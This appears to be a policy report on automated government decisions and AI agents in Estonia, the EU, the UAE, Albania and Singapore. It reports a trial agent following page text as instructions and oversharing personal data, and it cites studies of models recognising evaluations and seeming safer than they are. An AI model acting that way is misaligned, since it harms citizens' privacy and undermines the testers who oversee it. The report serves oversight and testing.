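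An official from the justice ministry explained to the constitutional committee of Estonia's parliament how the vehicle tax works (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026). Each tax decision is first recorded as a database entry with the owner's name, the date, the content of the decision and the payment deadlines. The decision is valid from then on, and the system creates a document only if the owner downloads one. A vehicle owner may therefore owe tax under a decision that no person has written or read.

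The courts have a similar procedure for undisputed debts. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes how a computer generates payment orders for claims of up to €8,000 from information the parties supply. A creditor can enforce an order in the same way as a judgment. Staff at Pärnu County Court still check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor has properly received the documents. The court tells the parties that it is using an expedited procedure, but the official description does not expressly mention that a computer produces the initial decision.

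The software doesn't weigh evidence, and if the debtor objects, the creditor has to pursue the claim in ordinary proceedings. This makes it very different from the "robot judge" that foreign newspapers have attributed to Estonia since 2019. The justice ministry publicly denied in 2022 that it was developing one.

Tax assessments and payment orders follow fixed rules that people wrote. Pilving did not describe the software behind the felling permits, but he compared automation to the instructions that officials already follow, which suggests that this software also follows fixed rules. Officials use Estonia's machine-learning models, such as the unemployment fund's job-prospects tool, only for advice.

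Mistakes in a fixed formula are easier to correct than mistakes by a language model. If the vehicle tax formula contains a mistake, it will miscalculate the tax on every car of the same kind, so the tax authority can find the mistake once and correct all the bills. A language model may treat two similar applicants differently because one writes better. That kind of error leaves no obvious pattern, and correcting one case doesn't reveal the others.

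### The bill on automated procedure

Estonian authorities have been automating decisions without a general law on the subject. Illimar Pärnamägi, head of the justice ministry's public law division, told the committee that under the current interpretation, an authority with a legal basis for a decision may automate it if no law expressly forbids this and the decision meets the usual requirements.

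An earlier bill to regulate decisions made by software lapsed. When the ministry tried again, the law faculty of the University of Tartu objected in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026) that the new draft did not distinguish between types of decision or take account of how much discretion the authority had. The faculty also found that the ministry had paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights. The bill that reached parliament did contain a limit on discretion, which the government had added during its own discussions.

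Under the text the committee approved, an authority could issue a decision without an official whenever the law leaves it no discretion. Where there is discretion, software could decide only in the cases and by the procedure set out in a specific law. Parliament would therefore have to go through the laws on benefits, permits and so on, one field at a time. The Taxation Act already has such a provision, which lets the tax authority issue automated decisions.

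The bill would also give people a right to personal contact with someone acting for the authority and a right to be heard, and the authority would have to inform them of both. The draft gave these rights to a party "or" an applicant, but the committee changed "or" to "and" so that no authority could choose which of them to listen to. Some Estonian lawyers see a right to personal contact as more than a way to correct errors. In *Tehisintellektil põhinevad vestlusrobotid haldusmenetluses. Võimalused ja ohud*, a master's thesis on chatbots in administrative procedure, Tänav (2025) treats whether people should always be able to deal with a real person at a public office as a question of human dignity.

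A request for a human is useful only if it interrupts the automated procedure. Estonian law requires an authority, as a rule, to hear people before it makes a decision against them, so the software should not send the widow a refusal until an official has considered what she says. The committee did not discuss whether her case would then stay with the official or go back to the software. It would be safer for the official to keep it, because people tend to ask for a human when their circumstances don't fit the form, and the software would only apply the same rule to the same answers again.

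If she asks only after the refusal, she may have to challenge it formally. The Riigikogu has passed a separate law raising fees for appeals to administrative courts by an average of 200%, although people with little money can still apply for help. The state spends almost nothing to issue an automated refusal, so higher fees shift more of the cost of mistakes to the people wrongly refused.

The committee spent much of its time on a smaller matter, the electronic seal. Software adds the seal to a document to prove which office issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The ministry had dropped an explicit requirement for it because the general rules on electronic documents already covered seals. The Supreme Court's judges wanted the requirement back. Pilving gave the example of parents who ask for a kindergarten place and get a reply that looks like ordinary correspondence. They may not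 realise that it is a final decision, and so miss the deadline for challenging it.

The committee agreed to require a seal except where the law lets an authority announce a decision informally. The ministry warned that this might require considerable changes to information systems, but it had not assessed this in detail. The seal will help people recognise a decision and prove that it is genuine, but it won't help them understand the reasons for it.

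On 4 June 2026 the committee asked parliament to hold the second reading on 10 June and, if the bill passed that reading, the final vote on 17 June. The minutes predate both dates, so they show what the committee approved but not whether the bill has become law.

### Why discretion is the hard case

Pärnamägi defined discretion as the possibility of reaching several lawful results from the same decision process. Calculating the vehicle tax involves no discretion, because two officials with the same data and the same formula must arrive at the same sum.

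The widow's case is different if the law says that a municipality *may* help residents in difficulty. The municipality could pay the whole bill, pay half, offer a loan or refuse, and any of these could be lawful if it has good reasons. Testers therefore have to judge the software's reasons, including whether it took into account what was unusual about the case, rather than compare its answer with a single correct one.

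The conservative opposition party Isamaa wanted a complete ban on automating such decisions and those that depend on undefined legal concepts, meaning terms in a law that somebody has to interpret. Its representative, Helir-Valdor Seeder, argued that a person, not a machine, should exercise discretion. Pärnamägi replied that there were no exact statistics, but that most administrative decisions probably involve discretion or undefined concepts, so the ban would prevent most automation.

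Pilving also opposed a ban. He argued that officials follow guidelines when they decide cases, and that software can follow some of these guidelines too. Other European countries have restrictions like the one Isamaa proposed, but Estonia has been more willing to experiment. He thought it mattered more whether people can be heard and give their reasons than whether a person or a machine makes each decision. He advised the committee to be moderately bold, and it rejected the ban by six votes to one.

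His argument is convincing for the routine part of a decision, such as checking whether a forest is old enough to fell, but weaker for the rest. A good official follows a guideline in normal cases and departs from it when a case isn't normal. A program with the same guideline built in will apply it every time unless its designers foresaw the exception. Villu Kõve, the chief justice, was more cautious in 2020. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, he thought AI might resolve some standard matters from start to finish where no discretion exists, with people stepping in for disputes and appeals.

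The committee also dropped the bill's requirement of a specific law for automated decisions that involve undefined concepts, which may matter more than the rejected ban. The government's version had required such a law for these decisions as well as for those involving discretion. The ministry asked for the change because almost any word can need interpretation, and Pärnamägi gave "document" as an example. A rule that stops automation whenever a law uses such a word would be unworkable.

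But the same change covers terms that are much harder to apply. Whether two people "run a household together" is a matter of interpretation, not discretion. If a benefit follows automatically from the answer, the committee's text would let software decide that they do without a specific law authorising it. A court can correct a wrong interpretation, but only if somebody brings a case. Parliament could have kept the stricter rule for concepts that require a judgment about someone's private life and relaxed it for the rest.

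### The limits in European law

Estonia must also follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Public offices mostly need the third exception, so the right to a human in the Estonian bill also helps Estonia comply with European law. The rules for criminal justice are stricter. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Estonia's Personal Data Protection Act generally prohibits purely automated decisions that harm people in that field.

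The word "solely" seems to let an office avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

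The ruling concerned private lending, but the same reasoning could apply to a public office. If officials almost always follow a program's recommendation to refuse a benefit, the recommendation may count as the decision. The office would then need a law that authorises the program to decide, even if an official signs the refusal. The court didn't say how often officials would have to disagree with the software for the decision to count as their own, but an office that doesn't record these disagreements will find it hard to defend itself.

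In February 2025 the court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too weak. The court held that people in her position are entitled to a clear explanation of which of their data the check used and how the data affected the result. A complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

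A fixed-rule system can meet this standard easily. The vehicle tax bill can show the car's emissions and weight and the amount that each adds. A language model makes this much harder, because it can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached the result. An authority would do better to have the model extract the facts from an application and leave the decision to fixed rules, which can then supply the explanation.

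The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The provider has to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on it, override its output and stop it. The public body using the system has to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

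These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for decisions about benefits and similar matters, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For older systems that public authorities already use, the original Act sets a deadline of August 2030.

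The AI Act also leaves gaps. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act will not cover the vehicle tax system. It does not treat a system as high-risk if the system only does preparatory work and doesn't build profiles of people. Both exclusions are understandable, but they mean the GDPR and national procedure law will remain the main protection against most automated decisions Estonians now receive.

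### Whether human review works

All these laws assume that a person reviewing a machine's proposal will notice when it is wrong. *Rakendamislõhe* (Kotšnova, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, examines how Estonian officials check AI output. Kotšnova interviewed 11 officials at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications for 30 to 40 minutes each. All were active users of AI, and colleagues had recommended many of them. They described the risks they saw, their own rules for using AI, and what they would do with its output in several scenarios.

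Officials who knew little about the risks tended to be wary and check a lot, and those who knew a great deal also checked a lot. Those who checked least knew a moderate amount about the risks and had more experience of using AI. They had probably learned from experience that the output is usually right, which makes the exceptions easier to miss.

Most of the officials checked a text more carefully when it would go out under their own name or to a colleague than when they only wanted to inform themselves. Some relied on skimming, which catches errors in a subject the reader knows well, but several said they often have to work on subjects they don't know. A few compared AI to a spreadsheet, whose sums nobody checks either, although a language model is far less predictable.

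Seven of the 11 mentioned invented facts as a risk, but five never mentioned bias. A reader can discover an invented fact by looking up the source. Bias is much harder to see, because each biased answer may look reasonable by itself.

The study covers 11 officials in one ministry that was probably more familiar with AI than most. They described their own habits, and nobody watched them work. Because they were spread over three levels of knowledge, one or two different interviews could have changed the pattern. They were also using AI for policy work, not for decisions about individual citizens. The thesis is useful mainly as a warning that an office shouldn't assume its most practised users are its best reviewers.

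Controlled experiments give firmer evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so expertise helped, but not enough to make them reliable reviewers. Experience here meant knowledge of the subject, not familiarity with the tool, so the result doesn't contradict Kotšnova's finding.

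The results for public administration are more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group. The civil servants did not, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more alert.

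Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied bias in hiring and lending decisions that about 1,400 professionals from Germany and Italy made with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Reviewers can spot some errors, but a reviewer who sees one case at a time is badly placed to spot discrimination. It shows up only across many cases, so somebody has to look at the totals.

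An office could test its reviewers by slipping a few deliberately wrong proposals into their work each month and counting how many they catch. For some cases, it could hide the proposal until the official has reached a conclusion. It should also track how much time each official has per case. If the software proposes 200 refusals a day and the reviewers catch only one planted error in five, the office has good reason to lower the daily number or stop calling the process human review.

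### The Emirates' plan for half of government services

In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. *Watch out for AI government*, by Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh in Project Syndicate, reports that the plan presents AI as a partner that analyses, decides, acts and improves itself in real time without human intervention. The government would rate ministries on how fast they adopt AI and how well they master it. The Emirati executive has set a target for all ministries at once, whereas Estonia's parliament would have to authorise automated discretion one law at a time.

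The target is hard to interpret because "half of services" counts all kinds of decision equally. A ministry could go a long way towards meeting it by automating renewals and certificates, where the answer is nearly always yes and mistakes are easy to correct. It could also meet it by automating refusals of residence permits.

The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own government, already offers more than 1,000 services through its TAMM app, from parking permits to medical appointments. An AI assistant in the app answers questions and helps people complete tasks. In October 2025 Abu Dhabi added AutoGov, which can handle recurring chores such as renewing a licence or paying a bill once the user has agreed. Such chores are a sensible place to start, since the user benefits and rarely has to argue with an official.

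The results Abu Dhabi publicises are mainly counts of services, users and transactions, which suggest that people find the app convenient. To judge how well software decides, outsiders would need other figures, such as how many applications it refuses, how many people appeal and how many of them win.

Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the federal plan reckless. They argue that an official's mistake harms one person, while an agent's may harm thousands before anyone notices. Because agents build each step on the one before, the cause of a mistake can also be impossible to trace. Automated systems tend to leave citizens to prove their innocence, which is hardest for people who have little time or money or don't speak the language well.

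The evidence comes from older systems in other countries. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because its software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded 1.7 billion Australian dollars from 433,000 welfare recipients. Arkansas and Idaho cut home care for severely disabled people by 20 to 50% based on algorithms, until courts stopped them.

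None of these systems was an AI agent, so they can't show how well agents would do. Robodebt didn't use a learned model. It took people's yearly income, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a debt. An official who did the same sums by hand would have reached the same wrong answer. In the Dutch case, the software only selected files for officials to review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials got no information about why the software had selected a family.

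The precedents are still a serious warning, though a slightly different one from the critics'. The worst harm came from unlawful rules and from offices that ignored complaints for years. An AI agent would fix neither problem and could make both worse by working faster. Of the critics' three points, the one about the burden of proof therefore seems the strongest, and it applies equally to simple and advanced software.

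People in the Emirates also have fewer ways to object than Estonians do. The federal data protection law lets people object to automated decisions but exempts government bodies. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and many depend on a residence permit tied to a job. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses legal status because the software can't recognise an employer's documents. A right to reach an official who can pause the decision would help that worker more than a better model would.

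### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has given an AI system a higher title than any other state has. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant with the face and voice of an actress, as the minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders from the ministries and make them "100% free of corruption".

Diella's documented work is more modest. It started in January 2025 as the assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helps people find services and obtain official documents. When Rama announced the new role, the government credited it with helping to issue 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services. As an assistant, it resembles a more active Bürokratt. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight of Diella's role in tenders,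 or of how it would prevent people from manipulating the software.

Diella is not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution allows only people who could be elected to parliament to become ministers. The president's decree on the new government avoided this problem by making Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he is clearly accountable for it. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional.

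It is less clear who would be making the decisions. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs e-Albania, built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging public tenders. The suspicions may prove unfounded, and the investigation concerned the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella. But it undermines the argument for the appointment, which was that software can't take bribes, because the people who build and run the software can.

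Even impartial software would leave much of the corruption in public tenders in place, because officials can rig a tender before any bids arrive, for example by requiring experience that only one company has. Software that scores the bids perfectly against those requirements will choose that company, and its apparent neutrality may make the result harder to challenge. AI could be more useful earlier, by comparing draft requirements across hundreds of tenders and reporting those that only one bidder could meet. An official would then have to explain any such requirement in writing before the tender opened.

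## Testing an agent before it reaches citizens

Albania gave its assistant a minister's title before explaining how anyone would oversee its decisions on tenders. Singapore started with trials and written rules. For four months from August 2025, its agencies and Google tested AI agents on public-sector tasks. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator, published guidance specifically for agents. GovTech, the government's technology agency, has its own, more technical framework.

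### Limits, responsibilities and approvals

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry press release, presents IMDA's framework as guidance for organisations that use agents, so a welfare office and a bank get the same advice. IMDA revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented on it.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts with the tools and data an agent can access. An agent that can change personal records or send messages outside the office can do far more damage than one that only reads public information. IMDA advises giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and no more authority than the person it acts for. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, IMDA prefers that the office block access to it rather than rely on written instructions.

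How much freedom an agent gets should depend on the task. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The company's agent now handles 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer has to approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

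IMDA's model divides responsibility for agents among the people in an organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams try to break them, and users follow the rules and report faults. An organisation that buys an agent from a vendor is still responsible for it. If the vendor reveals too little about how the agent handles data, IMDA suggests restricting the agent's access or finding another product.

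A person should approve any step that is high-stakes, irreversible or out of character for the agent, such as editing sensitive data or making a payment. IMDA also counts sending a message as irreversible, which matters for any office that writes to citizens. Requests for approval should be short and state the risk. If the agent can't reach the approver, it should not go ahead.

IMDA wants testers to follow the agent through the whole task before launch, because an agent can reach the right result by taking steps it shouldn't have. They should check whether it picks the right tools, follows the office's procedures, asks for approval when it should, and handles failures. They should also repeat each test, since the same input can produce different behaviour. After launch, the office should introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it. Changing the underlying AI model may require a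 full new review.

### How GovTech gets from capabilities to controls

IMDA's advice leaves an office to work out which precautions its own agent needs. GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework offers a method for this. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes an agent in three parts. The components are the AI model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how several agents work together, what each may access and how people monitor them. The capabilities are what the agent can do without help, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

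GovTech Singapore sorts agents by capability because tools change too quickly to write separate rules for each one, and because a single tool can allow many actions. Its *Introducing the ARC Framework* adds that an agent has a capability only if it has both the tool and permission to use it. An agent with a database connection but no permission to change entries therefore lacks the capability to alter records.

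Each capability leads to particular risks. For each risk, the office asks whether the failure would come from the agent's own error, an outsider's manipulation or a faulty tool. It then scores the risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and sets a threshold for each score. A risk that reaches both thresholds needs controls. Some controls are compulsory under the framework, some can be adapted, and others are for high-risk systems.

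Suppose a welfare office has an agent that reads benefit records and sends letters telling people what they will receive or which documents are missing. In ARC's terms, its two main capabilities are data management and official communication. The table uses risks and controls from Khoo and colleagues. The scores are invented, with a minimum of 3 for both impact and likelihood.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Needs controls? | Suitable controls |
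|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter promises money the person isn't entitled to | 4 | 3 | Yes | Standard templates, and human approval for sensitive letters |
| A document that someone uploads contains hidden instructions | 4 | 4 | Yes | Scan outside files and filter what the agent reads |
| The agent overwrites a benefit record | 4 | 3 | Yes | No permission to change records, and recoverable copies |
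| A letter reveals another person's data | 5 | 2 | No | No access to personal data unless strictly necessary |
| The recipient thinks an official wrote the letter | 2 | 4 | No | A statement that AI wrote it |

The fourth row shows a weakness in the method. Sending one claimant's medical details to another is the worst outcome in the table, but the method requires no controls for it because the office considers it unlikely. A public body would do better to require controls for every risk with an impact of 5, however rare. ARC also treats keeping personal data away from agents as a best practice for high-risk systems, whereas EU law requires any organisation to use no more personal data than it needs.

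Another problem is that the definition of official communication covers only messages that an agent sends without human oversight. If an official approves each letter, the agent no longer counts as having this capability, and the risks of false promises and unclear authorship drop out of the assessment. This rewards caution, but a hurried official will miss some false promises. The office should keep both risks on its list unless it has evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

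It could also remove names from the records before the agent reads them, and have an ordinary program add the name and address to the finished letter. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent receives only reference codes, while salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware. An agent that never receives a claimant's name can't put it in someone else's letter, although the ordinary program could still add the wrong address.

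ARC is a useful checklist, but nobody should apply it mechanically. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated it empirically. In their worked example of an imaginary research agent, the main text lists ten relevant risks and the appendix lists nine, but only three risk numbers appear in both. The appendix also places some controls beside the wrong risk. For example, the advice to declare that AI wrote a message appears under copyright. An office using ARC needs someone who understands the risks well enough to notice such errors.

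### What Singapore's trials found

In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo announced that agencies would get early access to Google's Project Mariner, a computer-use agent that operates a browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) ran the trial with Google. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the three tasks they chose.

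The agent did well at checking government websites. It found the inactive pages, filler text and test-site addresses that testers had planted. It could also judge whether a site's search returned results quickly enough.

In the second task, the agent tested the safety of chatbots. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent entered the test prompts with nearly full accuracy in various languages and formats. At first, though, the model's own content filters blocked some of the harmful prompts the test needed. According to IMDA, the agent also had trouble copying long replies correctly because it read them from screenshots. A tester who relied on its transcript could misjudge what a chatbot had said.

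The third task, applying for social assistance, came closest to what a personal agent would do in Estonia. The agent could guide someone through a complete application, notice missing or inconsistent financial details and ask about them. But in what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases", it included some personal information that testers had given it but the application didn't need. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on all the information it had.

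This mistake is easy to overlook because the application still looks complete. Someone applying for help with rent might find that their agent had told the office about an old illness. The agent sometimes asked for confirmation first, but an applicant anxious about the rent may well agree to anything that seems likely to help. Fintech News Singapore also reports that the agent occasionally mistook text on a page for an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites.

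CSA concludes that such agents could reduce the need for helplines and in-person assistance. The trial supports this as a possibility, but to establish it, the agencies would have to compare people who apply with and without an agent, and measure how many get the right benefit and how much work officials have to redo.

GovTech has gone further with agents for its own staff. It introduced two coding assistants in October 2025 and a third, Claude Code, in April 2026. At first only GovTech employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech meanwhile built central logging and a way to connect to approved tools, then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. It found that constant requests for approval tired people out, so it let the assistants run some commands without approval inside a closed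 environment. Coding assistants are a sensible place to begin because a developer can test a program before anyone depends on it, whereas the recipient of a letter can't test it first.

### Which rules are binding

IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. According to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC), the agency's responsible AI team developed ARC to improve how the government builds and uses AI. ARC isn't law either, and its compulsory controls bind only organisations that choose to apply it. GovTech has also written an introduction for public servants on agents, which GovInsider's *Clearing the air about agentic AI in government* describes as guidance.

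Singapore's agencies do have binding rules, but these are more general. Agencies must follow the government's internal technology manual, IM8. The Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018 makes it an offence for officials to disclose or misuse government data without authorisation. The country's main privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act, doesn't apply to public agencies.

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, covers public bodies in Estonia as well as companies. It requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. If the risk remains high despite these safeguards, the organisation must consult the Data Protection Inspectorate, which normally has up to eight weeks to respond.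 An agent that reads disability benefit records would almost certainly need an assessment, because it would process health data about thousands of people.

The AI Act also requires public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must cover who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the authority that supervises AI. This duty, also postponed to December 2027, would apply to an agent that assesses whether people qualify for benefits. It might not cover an agent that only puts an official's decision into a letter, even though a badly worded letter could lead someone to miss a deadline.

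| | Status | What the office does before launch |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Limits the agent, assigns responsibility and tests it |
| ARC | Binding only where an organisation adopts it | Scores risks and applies controls |
| Data protection impact assessment | Binding now for high-risk data processing | Writes an assessment and may have to consult the regulator |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Due to bind public bodies from December 2027 | Writes an assessment and reports the results |

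An office could complete either European assessment without running the agent. Separately, the GDPR expects organisations to test their security measures regularly, and the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to test it against standards set in advance. An office that builds its own system counts as the provider. Singapore's guidance is more useful to testers than the European rules, but the European rules are legally binding. Estonian offices could use both, since the 2024 audit found little independent testing there.

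### What a successful test can show

Suppose the welfare office tests its agent on 300 letters and finds no serious mistakes. The office can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, because an agent that gets one letter in a hundred wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the office sends 10,000 letters a month, up to about 100 of them could contain serious mistakes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need to test about 30,000 letters without finding a serious mistake.

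Even this calculation holds only if the test letters resemble the real ones. An agent's behaviour depends on the documents it reads, and people will send the office things that no tester thought of, such as photographs of handwritten notes or letters in three languages. Attackers can also try hundreds of wordings until one works, so a low average error rate is a poor guide to how the agent will handle them.

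Testers have to search for weak points too. IMDA describes a test of an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers used seven accounts with different access rights and asked for information those accounts shouldn't see. They asked indirectly over several messages, and sometimes supplied partly correct information to get the agent to complete it. The welfare office could do the same by asking about a claimant in another district. Even if such a test finds no leak, there may still be one.

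An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave AI models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. People scored 0.92. The models classified records of agents' tasks more accurately than ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before launch.

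Singapore's website trial suggests how this could happen in a public office. The agent's job there was to spot things like filler text and the addresses of test sites, and it could do so. A benefits agent with the same ability could easily recognise a test full of invented claimants on a test server. It wouldn't necessarily behave differently as a result. But if it had learned to be more careful when a task looks like a test, it would seem safer than it is, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

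Reading the agent's reasoning helped Singapore's testers understand why the agent had passed on unnecessary details, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

A more realistic test would run the agent on past cases, with its ability to send letters switched off, so that officials could compare its drafts with the letters the office sent. In Estonia the office would need a legal basis for using real people's records this way, and should cover the test in its impact assessment. The office could then let the agent write to a small group of claimants while officials read every letter. If the agent made many more mistakes in these letters than in the earlier tests, the office would know not to trust those tests. RIA's Aruait pilot could try this on one Estonian service.

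Technical limits are valuable here because they hold whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test. An agent with no permission to change benefit records can't delete one. Testers can then concentrate on the harm it could still do, such as writing a polite, clear letter that gives incorrect information.

### The disagreement in Tallinn

Panellists at the Tallinn Digital Summit in November 2026 disagreed about whether testing can keep up with AI agents, ComplexDiscovery reports. Speakers in the final sessions were also divided over verification and binding law. One example in those sessions was a piece of software that agents had rebuilt in 70 minutes. An AI model had estimated the work at more than 20 person-years.

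The example shows why someone might doubt that testing can keep up. Twenty person-years is about 32,000 hours of work. Even if people needed only one hour to check what would have taken 20 hours to write, they would spend 1,600 hours, a full working year, reviewing 70 minutes of output.

But people don't have to do all the checking. Singapore's trial showed that agents can carry out large numbers of routine tests, and testers of rebuilt software can often compare it automatically with the original. Automated checking works best where there is a clear right answer. A program can check whether a letter states the correct amount, but judging whether a worried claimant will understand the letter is much harder to automate.

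Public offices also have more control than software developers do over how quickly they adopt a new version of an agent. A welfare office can keep the old version until tests of the new one are finished, or leave the letters to officials in the meantime.

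## Recording and limiting access to personal data

A log is the best evidence of what an agent in a public office has read. X-Road signs and stores each request, but few citizens could obtain or understand these records. Estonia's data tracker, a page in the state portal and its app, shows people who has looked at their data, when and for what purpose.

### What the data tracker shows

The tracker has been on eesti.ee since 2017. It collects entries only when someone logs in and opens it, by sending their personal code to the databases that have joined. Each database searches its own log, and the tracker puts the results in a single list, as Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the memorandum to a bill that would expand the service.

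A person who finds a lookup odd can ask the office that made it to explain the entry. Without the tracker, she would have to guess which registers to write to, and the GDPR gives each of them up to a month to reply. The draft of July 2026, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), would let the tracker process the name and personal code of both the official who made a query and the person it concerned. This could deter officials from improper lookups, such as checking on a neighbour.

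Some lookups would appear late under that draft, and others never:

| Kind of lookup | What the person would see |
|---|---|
| One public body queries another's database | An entry from the body that asked |
| A company gets data from a state database | An entry from the database that released the data |
| A lookup that the law allows a body to keep secret, for example in a criminal investigation | An entry after the restriction ends |
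| An official searches the office's own database | Probably nothing, because the draft covers exchanges between databases |
| A lookup in a database that holds no Estonian personal codes, serves only an international treaty or is not on X-Road | Nothing |

The body that restricts a person's right to know decides when to hide an entry, and RIA has no say. Sepp and colleagues refused to exempt a whole database just because some of its lookups are secret. They point out that almost any database might contain a few secret lookups, and that people are entitled to see them once the reason for secrecy has gone. The rule is sound, but it depends on someone remembering to lift the restriction. The July draft gave RIA the task of checking that databases join, but not of checking why a particular lookup is still hidden after four years.

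Entries would stay visible for three years, to match the time limit for claiming compensation from the state. In the memorandum, the three years start on the day the entry appears in the portal, but in the draft itself they seem to start with the query. If the draft's wording prevailed, an entry hidden for four years would expire before anyone could read it.

### From 22 databases to about 300

Joining the tracker is voluntary, and only 22 databases have done so in nine years, including the Population Register and health data. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would make joining compulsory for more than 300 databases. The bill still needs parliament's approval. The final deadline is the end of 2030, though the government expects that most could join during 2027 (Tähismaa, 2026, *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*). About 70 databases a year would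 have to join to meet the deadline, compared with two or three a year so far.

Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, presents the tracker as a choice of values, in which people check on the state and not the other way round. The expansion would cover databases that the police and the Internal Security Service use. Daily Baltic reports that Pakosta also said the tracker had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. She gave no details, so it is unclear whether citizens or officials found these cases in the logs.

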